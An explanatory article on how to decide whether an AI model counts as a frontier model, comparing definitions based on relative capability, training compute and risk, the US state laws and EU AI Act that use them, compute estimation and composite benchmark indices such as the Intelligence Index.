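# How to Judge Whether an AI Model Is a Frontier Model

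## What people mean by a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. People disagree about how near it has to be, and the answer can determine whether a model qualifies. In October 2026, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place. The index is a widely followed score that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Days later the firm changed the tests and the model dropped to ninth, as Pearl reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (2026).

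Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model 3 points behind the leader on the Friday and 12 points behind on the Tuesday, although the model itself had not changed. Anyone who had called it a frontier model on the Friday had either been wrong or now had to explain why the new score did not count. It helps to know first what the word "frontier" is for and who is using it.

### Where the term came from

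The phrase took hold in policy writing in 2023. That July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied it to very capable models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They worried that nobody can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, that a released model is hard to protect from misuse, and that capabilities spread quickly once they exist. They wanted rules that would apply before anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous, so they based the definition on what a model could do, whether or not it had done it yet. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

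That same summer Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives its purpose as the safe and responsible development of frontier models, but the definition no longer mentioned danger. According to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, the founders meant large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only models that aren't out yet, because a released model is itself an existing one. Companies that signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 used a looser definition. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a model has to "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This includes a model that catches up with the leaders,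 but leaves open what to call one that comes within a few points of them, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

"Frontier model" has two meanings, which Toner and Fist distinguished in *Regulating the AI Frontier* after a series of workshops in 2023. It can mean a model at the current cutting edge or any model above a set level of risk. Over time, the second group fills up with models far behind the best. Ordinary usage follows the first meaning, so a model stops counting as a frontier model once the cutting edge moves past it.

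A model can lose its frontier status within months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a May 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), listed seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that four of the ten highest-scoring models on its index were less than ten days old, and that six laboratories had a model above 50 points, up from two in early June. By late October, the top three models on the index were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, none of them on Sexton's list. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a newer member of the V4 family, scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader.

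The tests also change, so a score is nearly meaningless without its date and test version. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because models had saturated it, meaning they scored so high that it no longer distinguished between them. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more training, scored 55 in October on a harder version.

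### Neighbouring terms

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. The term doesn't imply that the model is good. Although nearly every model people call a frontier model is a foundation model, most foundation models are far from the frontier.

"State of the art" means the best result so far on some task. Sexton and others use it loosely as a synonym for the frontier, but a narrow system can also be state of the art. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, could lead its field for years without being a general-purpose model. Different general models lead on different tasks. In the October index, six models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, each led at least one of the nine tests.

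"General-purpose AI model" is a legal term from the European Union's AI Act. It covers many modest models, and the Act reserves its heavier duties for a smaller class "with systemic risk". Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term to prevent confusion with the Act. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the EU's smaller class with the "dual-use foundation model" of a 2023 US executive order and the "frontier model" of researchers and laboratories. The paper argues that all three terms address the same problem but are not synonyms, since a model can fall under one and not another.

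The term "frontier" has no settled scope. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also counts models at the leading edge of a specialised domain, along with the agents and robots built on them. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreed definition. Among the competing views it includes is the criticism that the term is hype, which draws attention away from present harms towards imagined ones. That criticism of the label's political effects may well be right, but it doesn't help a buyer judge whether one model is nearly as good as another.

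### Who applies the label, and what a mistake costs

Regulators use the label to determine which developers have legal duties. Under the European, Californian and New York laws that Sexton summarises, developers of the covered models must publish technical documentation, report incidents or assess risks, depending on the place. Wrongly applying the label makes a firm with a harmless model pay for paperwork and lawyers, while wrongly withholding it allows a hazardous model to be released with nobody obliged to assess it. A vague definition can cause problems even before anyone misjudges a case. *Legal Considerations* points out that a firm that cannot tell whether it is covered may do too much out of caution, or accidentally do too little and then face a penalty.

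Evaluators use the label "frontier model" to decide which models to test. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Evaluators should include borderline models, because testing a model unnecessarily wastes some staff time and computing, but failing to test a frontier model is worse. If Anderljung and colleagues are right that dangerous abilities can arise without anyone noticing, any that arise in an untested model will stay unnoticed.

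Buyers have reason to be stricter, though they can err in both directions. A company that wrongly takes a model for a frontier one finds out when the model fails at work the benchmarks did not cover. Buyers can also spend too much by accepting only the top model. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5 on the index at about an eighth of the cost per task ($1.27 against $10.04), so a buyer who insists on the top model may be paying much more for a difference that does not affect its own work. Price per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) can also mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro sold at half the per-token price of Opus 5.5, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* puts its output over the whole index at 150 million tokens, against a median of 87 million, so a low price per token does not necessarily mean a low bill.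 Ravindran and colleagues think most of this trouble starts earlier, when organisations do not define what the task requires and so buy more capability than they need.

Governments read the same numbers as a comparison of countries. When the index changed, the gap between its leader and the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, went from 3 points to 12. A ministry could have concluded from the first figure that China had nearly caught up, or from the second that it had not, and set trade or research policy accordingly. Countries that aren't competing to build the best models also have money at stake. Ravindran and colleagues argue that India should neither copy the vast training programmes of the United States and China nor remain a mere customer of foreign systems. A downloadable model close to the best would make this middle course easier, but if the model only looked close, public services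 would end up relying on a weaker system than their planners expected.

Developers also apply the label to their own models. Pearl observed that Google mentioned Gemini 4 Carbon's first place on the new index in the second sentence of its announcement. Moonshot AI wrote in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that its model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". A seller loses sales at once if it wrongly denies that its model is a frontier model, but loses little by wrongly claiming that it is until customers notice. The same seller may well prefer to deny it when a regulator asks. The developers' claims may still be true, but somebody else has to check them. Artificial Analysis usually does this, but its standing is limited because, as Pearl also remarks, it is a recently founded private firm and not a standards body.

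Given how differently these mistakes fall, it would be surprising if one line suited everybody.

### The vocabulary of a score

Kimi K3.1 Pro can serve to introduce most of the terms.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Moonshot AI's page *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion of them for this model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The Californian and New York laws concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

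Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, teaches a model to predict large amounts of data. Post-training is all the training after that. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving the existing Kimi K3 much more post-training across what the company describes as hundreds of domains. Most of this was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Users can often choose a model's reasoning effort, which is how much working-out it does before it answers. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on low effort and 58 on maximum, with maximum effort costing ten times as much per task. On low effort, the October leader scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, so the name "Opus 5.5" alone doesn't fully describe what an evaluator ran.

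A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects, graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and token budget used to run the model during the test. Artificial Analysis runs its research-physics benchmark, CritPt, in a harness where models can execute Python code, and the same questions without that tool would be a different test. Small differences in set-up, or chance, can reverse the order of two closely matched models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot AI's own figures put K3.1 Pro just behind Opus 5.5 (65.7% to 66.4%), while Artificial Analysis ranks K3.1 Pro first, at 67%.

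A model's weights are roughly the same thing as its parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, though licences differ in what they permit. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model for its first days. Customers reached it through Moonshot AI's products and programming interface, and Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary. By 4 November its weights were on Hugging Face under Moonshot AI's own licence, which let anyone download a copy but didn't change how capable the model was.

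### Tier-one quality

People who compare models also describe some as "tier one". The phrase has no official definition and often means little more than "among the ones worth considering". A usable definition is a model that performs dependably near the best across most kinds of task, not only on selected tests.

"Most" is necessary because no model would qualify under "all". Even Opus 5.5, which led the October index, came first on only three of the index's nine tests. "Most" also excludes a model that is outstanding in only one subject. K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 34% to GPT-6 Astra's 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which sets scientific research tasks in the same kind of environment. "Dependably" has to be relative because the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 was 46%, so no model would meet a standard of near-perfect reliability.

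The meaning of "near" is still a matter of judgement. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, with the top three models scoring 58, 57 and 55. Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, and K3.1 Pro scored 46. These scores don't determine whether the cutoff should be above 50, excluding both Gemini 4 Argon and K3.1 Pro, or below 46, including both.

The steps of the judgement are ordered because a later one can overturn an earlier one. The definition comes first, because without it two people can agree on every score and still disagree about the label. An overall score then quickly rules out most models. The next step is to check the remaining models on tests their developers cannot have seen, and then for breadth, since an average can hide a weak subject. Prior exposure to test questions or weakness in some subjects could have contributed to the fall of K3.1 Pro. The new index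 relied more on private questions, but the physicist Stephen Hsu, whom Pearl cites, suspected that Chinese laboratories had not given priority to mathematics and science. Consistency is next, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the second attempt. Evidence from training and architecture comes late because it can explain a surprising result or cast doubt on one, but a parameter count can't show that a model can do the work. The last step is the verdict, which should be dated.

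## Choosing a definition: relative capability, training compute or risk

Written definitions of a frontier model rest on how the model's abilities compare with those of other models, how much computation its developer used to train it, or how much harm it could do. These criteria often give different results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents data on how the company's models had developed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including some that set performance records. Those record-setting models were frontier models by ability, but not by the compute threshold in all three American state laws on the subject.

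### Capability relative to other models

The strictest definition in use is the one companies accepted in Seoul in 2024, which requires a model to "match or exceed" the most advanced models. How strict it is depends on how many models count as "the most advanced", which the Seoul text doesn't specify. If only the top scorer counts, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only frontier model on the October index, since GPT-6 Astra scored one point lower. If the top five count, Gemini 4 Argon, in sixth place, still would not qualify. The definition also has no exception for a model that reaches the leaders' level a few months late.

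Two later definitions include some models that trail the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", on a range of ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The paper's own definition, written to decide whose work outside auditors should inspect, covers any general-purpose model or system that is at most a year behind the best on a broad suite of general benchmarks.

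Suppose model A comes out in January 2025 and scores 50, model B comes out in June 2025 and scores 55, and model C comes out in February 2026 and scores 52. In February 2026, only A has been out for twelve months. C beats A, so C is a frontier model under the Forum's test, even though B came out eight months earlier and scores higher. In June 2026, B reaches twelve months and C stops qualifying. The auditing paper's test gives the same result. C is eight months behind at release, because B passed its level the previous June, and it crosses the one-year limit that summer. C would never have qualified under the Seoul wording.

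The two tests differ in borderline cases. The Forum's test accepts either ordinary benchmarks or high-risk assessments, so a model can pass on dangerous abilities alone. Brundage and colleagues include systems as well as models, so a company that adds substantial new tools to someone else's model may have built a frontier system without training anything.

Both tests are generous, because a year is a long time in this field. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If it was then state of the art, as Sexton judged, it remains a frontier model under the one-year test until at least April 2027, although newer models had overtaken it by October. That is acceptable for an auditor, but probably not for a buyer who wants the best available model.

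How many models count as frontier also depends on how fast the leaders improve. If the best score rises 20 points in a year, a model 20 points behind the leader is a year behind, but if it rises only 3, a model has to be within 3 points. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems would qualify if general capability scores rose more slowly, and many would if they rose faster. Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-point gap in October qualifies could therefore depend on how much the best score had risen over the previous year. Anyone using the test has to know what the leaders scored a year earlier on the same version of the same suite, and also has to solve the separate problem of combining the suite's results into one score.

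### Training compute in law

American legislators have mostly defined frontier models by training compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). Its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar compute threshold, a $100 million minimum compute cost, and a clause covering distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's output). Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation clause and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also match California's definition.

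All three state measures are now law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms, but the details are still changing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California still has to make in carrying out its law. On 18 November the governor's office announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

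The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, unless the developer shows that the model is inferior to the most advanced models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is very nearly the Seoul wording. The European category is therefore based on relative capability, and the compute threshold determines who has the burden of proof.

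The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can change the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve. According to Maldonado, California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

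| Measure | Compute line | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Law; implementation under way |
| New York RAISE Act | As California, since March 2026 | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | Law |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | As California | Draft |
| Anthropic's proposed federal bill | Above 10^25 | Draft |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, rebuttable; the Commission can also designate models below it | Law |
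| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, final text | Above 10^26 and over $100 million in computing cost | Vetoed in 2024 |

The bill that Anthropic drafted has revived the debate in Washington over the compute threshold. It would class models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would eventually cover start-ups far below the leaders' scale, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Anthropic's disclosure four days later cast doubt on that comparison, because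 most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than ten times the threshold compute. Sacks may still be right about the burden on small firms.

### Working out a model's training compute

A rule of thumb gives the compute of a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into making the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the model. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so its active parameters can be a small fraction of the total.

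A model with 104 billion active parameters requires 6 × 104 billion, or about 6.2 × 10^11, operations per training token. It would reach the European presumption threshold of 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 160 trillion. The calculation uses active parameters rather than total parameters, so a very large mixture-of-experts model can stay under a threshold that an ordinary model of the same total size would cross.

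This leaves out post-training compute, which can push a model over a threshold. If the developer pretrains the same model on 100 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.2 × 10^25, which is below 10^26, but post-training that used another two-thirds as much compute would take the total over. California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so an estimate from parameters and tokens gives only a lower bound. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure does include post-training.

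Developers can also train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The forum user Vladimir Nesov says 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with the usual two times on older chips. A statute that counts "integer or floating-point operations" treats an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so two developers could run the same chips for the same time and report quite different totals.

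### The case for compute

Training compute has an advantage over tests of ability because a developer knows the figure before the model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, agrees that regulating by capabilities and risks would be more direct. But governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained or even released it, by which time someone may have misused or stolen it. A compute threshold lets a regulator demand a risk assessment before the training run starts.

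He also thinks it keeps the burden small, because only a few companies can afford runs at that scale, once or twice a year, and compliance costs little compared with the run itself. Everyone else knows in advance that the rules don't apply to them. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute is easy to measure and verify, is hard to manipulate, and tracks performance more closely than parameter count or dataset size does. If the dispute is over whether a run used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the parties can check the records. Deciding whether a model "matches" the leaders requires agreeing on the tests, reasoning effort and harness, and two honest parties could argue about those for months.

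How easy the figure is to verify depends on who is checking. A regulator can ask to see the training records, but an outsider has to estimate. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the December disclosure he worked out what the figures would be at a quarter of that. An error of that size would put a model on the wrong side of the American threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language article by 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Public lists of models that exceed a threshold may therefore include some that fall below it.

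### How efficiency makes a threshold stale

Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or better algorithms. Barnett (2025) calls the second "algorithmic progress". A compute threshold measures only compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 FLOP a little over two years later. If it falls tenfold each year, the same drop takes one year.

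Estimates of the actual rate vary enormously. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the training compute needed to match an ability other models already have might fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, the requirement would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in under seven months. A critic of the post replied that the figure depends heavily on models such as Grok 3, which are easy to improve on because their developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and expected that leaving out the inefficient models would bring the estimate back to about what earlier work had found. That seems right, so the 60-fold figure shouldn't be used to predict how soon a typical threshold will become outdated.

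Progress appears to have sped up in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to data OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Better algorithms could explain the change, but so could much larger training runs, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

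Anthropic's disclosure is more direct evidence because it gives compute and results for the same company's models. Kaplan attributed the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress. He also wrote that pretraining loss, despite serious faults of its own, is "still a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

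Pretraining loss misses capability gained after pretraining, and so does pretraining compute. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3, which had far more reinforcement learning, scored 149. Much of the difference in scores came after pretraining. Brundage and colleagues criticize early regulations that counted pretraining compute on the same grounds, because reinforcement learning and the computing a model uses while it answers have since grown in importance.

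A regulator can try to fix this by moving the threshold, but there are good reasons to move it either way. Belfield expected it to rise over time so that it would always cover only a few systems. Model counts support raising it. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the White House adopted that figure in October 2023, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Sexton cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of 239 models above 10^26 by 2030 and 357 above 10^25. Efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, because some of the best models already fall below it. Raising it would miss more of these efficient models, while lowering it would cover more small firms, and no single number avoids both problems. Belfield acknowledged that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if there were significant algorithmic improvements.

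The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As algorithms improved, that clause would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The final text dropped the clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, so fewer models would qualify as computing got cheaper. *Legal Considerations* describes the earlier version as guarding against covering too few models and the later one as guarding against covering too many. The governor vetoed the bill.

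### Definitions by risk

If the label is meant to identify dangerous models, it could be defined by danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order did this in its main definition, and used the compute threshold only until officials could write something better. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model with the underlying ability to help with a weapon counted even if its safeguards made it refuse.

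Developers use similar ideas in their safety policies, which specify in advance the abilities that would require stronger protections. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared three companies' wording for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of usable weaknesses. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

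To make such thresholds comparable, they propose calculating expected harm. For each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $30 million, and $10 million of that is due to the model. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for an ordinary public service, less for restricted access, and possibly more for open weights, because anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards.

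That last factor makes sense for risk, but it makes the method unsuitable for measuring quality. A model's expected harm can rise when its developer publishes the weights, even though its capabilities haven't changed. The inputs are also hard to get. The cyber calculation relies on the authors' own illustrative estimates for several key quantities, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to set a figure. Collecting such evidence takes a lot of work. For example, one kind of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes has novices carry out a simulated version of the steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, to see how much the help improves their success.

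The state laws also refer to risk, but they use training compute to decide which models they cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to guard against catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the laws cover a harmless model above that threshold but not a dangerous one trained with 10^25.

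### Hard cases

The December disclosure is a real case of a leading model trained with modest compute. The relative tests include such a model, but the American state laws leave it out. The European presumption applies if the model used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can still designate it if it used less. Anthropic's statement, however, concerned most of its 2026 models and did not give a figure for each. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that the models below that line are mostly from the Opus series. If so, the state laws still cover Anthropic as a company and miss only some of its models, though they could miss a rival with a single efficient model altogether.

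Distillation produces the same gap at lower cost. A developer who trains a small model on the output of a large one gets much of the large model's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Maldonado lists several other techniques with a similar effect, including pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models by name, but no American state law has done so since the March amendments. Under a relative test, a distilled model qualifies if its scores are high enough, however it was trained. How much quality survives distillation has to be measured by testing the model, because it can't be determined from a compute count.

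A narrow scientific model such as AlphaFold fails nearly every test here. The Seoul, Forum and auditing definitions all concern general-purpose models, and the state laws cover only foundation models. Only the risk-based approach gives a good reason to consider narrow systems, since one trained on biological data might be dangerous even if it scores badly on general benchmarks. The 2023 executive order set the threshold for such models at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. Brundage and colleagues suggest one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, with any one being enough for a model to qualify. When the purpose is to judge overall quality, a narrow model is out of scope, however good it is.

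When another firm fine-tunes a model, the new model's frontier status under a relative test depends on its own performance and may differ from the original's. Who counts as the new model's developer is a separate question. Brundage and colleagues count a company as the developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities through further training, but not if it merely hosts a service on which customers do their own fine-tuning.

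Laws based on training compute have trouble with fine-tuned models. The final SB 1047 covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For a model with 104 billion active parameters, that compute threshold would be about 48 trillion tokens, which is more typical of pretraining, so hardly any fine-tuning would have met it. California's current law adds later training to the original total. Under a literal reading, someone who lightly fine-tunes a very large open-weight model could become the developer of a new frontier model, though the strictest duties would still apply only above $500 million in revenue. Ziosi and colleagues have this sort of question in mind when they discuss which companies the law should reach.

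### Which models set the bar

A relative definition needs a list of models to compare against, but the leading laboratories have models that the public can't use. The charts that Anthropic published in December end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 notes that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported on another unreleased system, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

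If the comparison includes internal models, there may be no model on sale that can "match or exceed" the most advanced. Even the model at the top of every public ranking would be somewhat behind the frontier. This describes the technology accurately and matters to someone trying to foresee next year's dangers, but it is of little use to a hospital choosing between two services.

The Forum's phrase "widely deployed" sets the lowest bar, because it leaves out both internal models and those available only to selected customers. According to Sexton, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models for cyber work to selected companies and organisations in the spring of 2026. Such a model can itself be a frontier model under the Forum's test, but it doesn't raise the bar for others, because the twelve-month period starts only when a model is widely deployed. The more the leading developers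 restrict their models, the easier it is for others to qualify. A country or company that looks six months behind on released models may be further behind, by however long the leaders withhold their best ones.

Released models are easier to measure because independent evaluators can run them, repeat the tests and publish the settings. For internal models, outsiders mostly have charts that the developer makes using its own index and publishes when it chooses. A public verdict should therefore compare released models with each other and say that it does so. It should also include models on restricted release if an independent body has tested them, and note that most people can't get access to them.

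### Which definition suits which user

Regulators who want to act before a model exists need a compute threshold, because they have nothing else to measure. After December's disclosure, a threshold of 10^26 alone is hard to defend as a complete definition. The European arrangement works better for this purpose. It sets a lower threshold, lets developers show that their model is not among the most advanced, and allows regulators to designate models that fall below the threshold. It covers more harmless models at first and needs officials who can judge capability claims. Maldonado wants the US Congress to task CAISI with writing and regularly updating a definition based on capabilities, which would supply some of that expertise.

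Evaluators and auditors are better off with the one-year test, because its breadth is an advantage when missing a model is worse than testing one unnecessarily. They should add a separate criterion for narrow systems with dangerous abilities, and include internal models wherever a developer gives them access.

A government comparing its industry with another country's will learn more from each country's lag, in months, behind the best models released by a stated date than from a yes-or-no label. A developer announcing a new model should have to meet the Seoul wording and name the rival models and the test version, since "frontier" in an advertisement implies that the model equals the best, not that it is up to a year behind.

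Buyers can ignore training compute and leave dangerous capabilities to a separate safety review. They need to know how a model compares with the best one they can actually obtain. The acceptable gap is a few points on a current index or a few months, much tighter than a year. Capability is only half of tier-one quality, and the other half is consistency. No definition in law or industry requires a model to do well every time it repeats a task, so buyers who need dependable work have to test for that separately.

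## Scoring overall capability with composite indices

A relative definition of a frontier model needs a composite index, a single score that combines the results of many tests. Some evaluators take an average of the test results, choosing how much weight each test gets. Others use a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together.

### Why one benchmark can't place a model

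Kimi K3 solved 85.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 12.6% in Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. Artificial Analysis replaced the older test with the newer one in its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Someone who saw only the older result would think K3 had nearly mastered command-line work.

Very different models can get similar scores on a test that is close to saturation. CAISI (2026) gave four models one such test, made up of problems from a 2024 student mathematics contest, and all four scored between 93% and 96%. The small model GPT-5.4 mini came within 3 points of GPT-5.5, but on difficult computer-security challenges it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. The cheaper model may well be nearly as good at contest mathematics, but a buyer who looked only at those scores would have thought it nearly as good overall.

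Benchmarks also suit the models of their own period. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. Until 2024, the standard tests were school-level word problems, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. OpenAI's o1-preview made those too easy in September 2024, and evaluators turned to competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of highly specialised academic questions. Since 2025, the important tests have had models write software, search the web and use tools over many steps. According to the paper, people design a benchmark to distinguish between current models, developers work on it until it no longer does, and then everyone loses interest. Every 2023 model would probably have scored near zero on a benchmark hard enough to be useful for Kimi K3.

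### Averaging the tests

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and "general". Each category contains two or three tests. In science, for example, Terminal-Bench-Science makes up 15% of the whole index and the physics benchmark CritPt makes up 10%.

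Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model architectures, works out a score for each category. On 2 November, Mistral Large 4 had 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category:

(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) ÷ 4 ≈ 26

Its official total was 26.0. The two figures don't always match this closely. One of the tests, AA-Briefcase, gives models long office projects and produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, because graders partly judge the work by comparing two models' submissions. To include the rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Kimi K3's rating of 1,496 becomes 0.498, which adds about 7.5 points to the total at a weight of 15%. The company freezes the rating it uses in the average when it first adds a model, but the rating on its website can keep changing.

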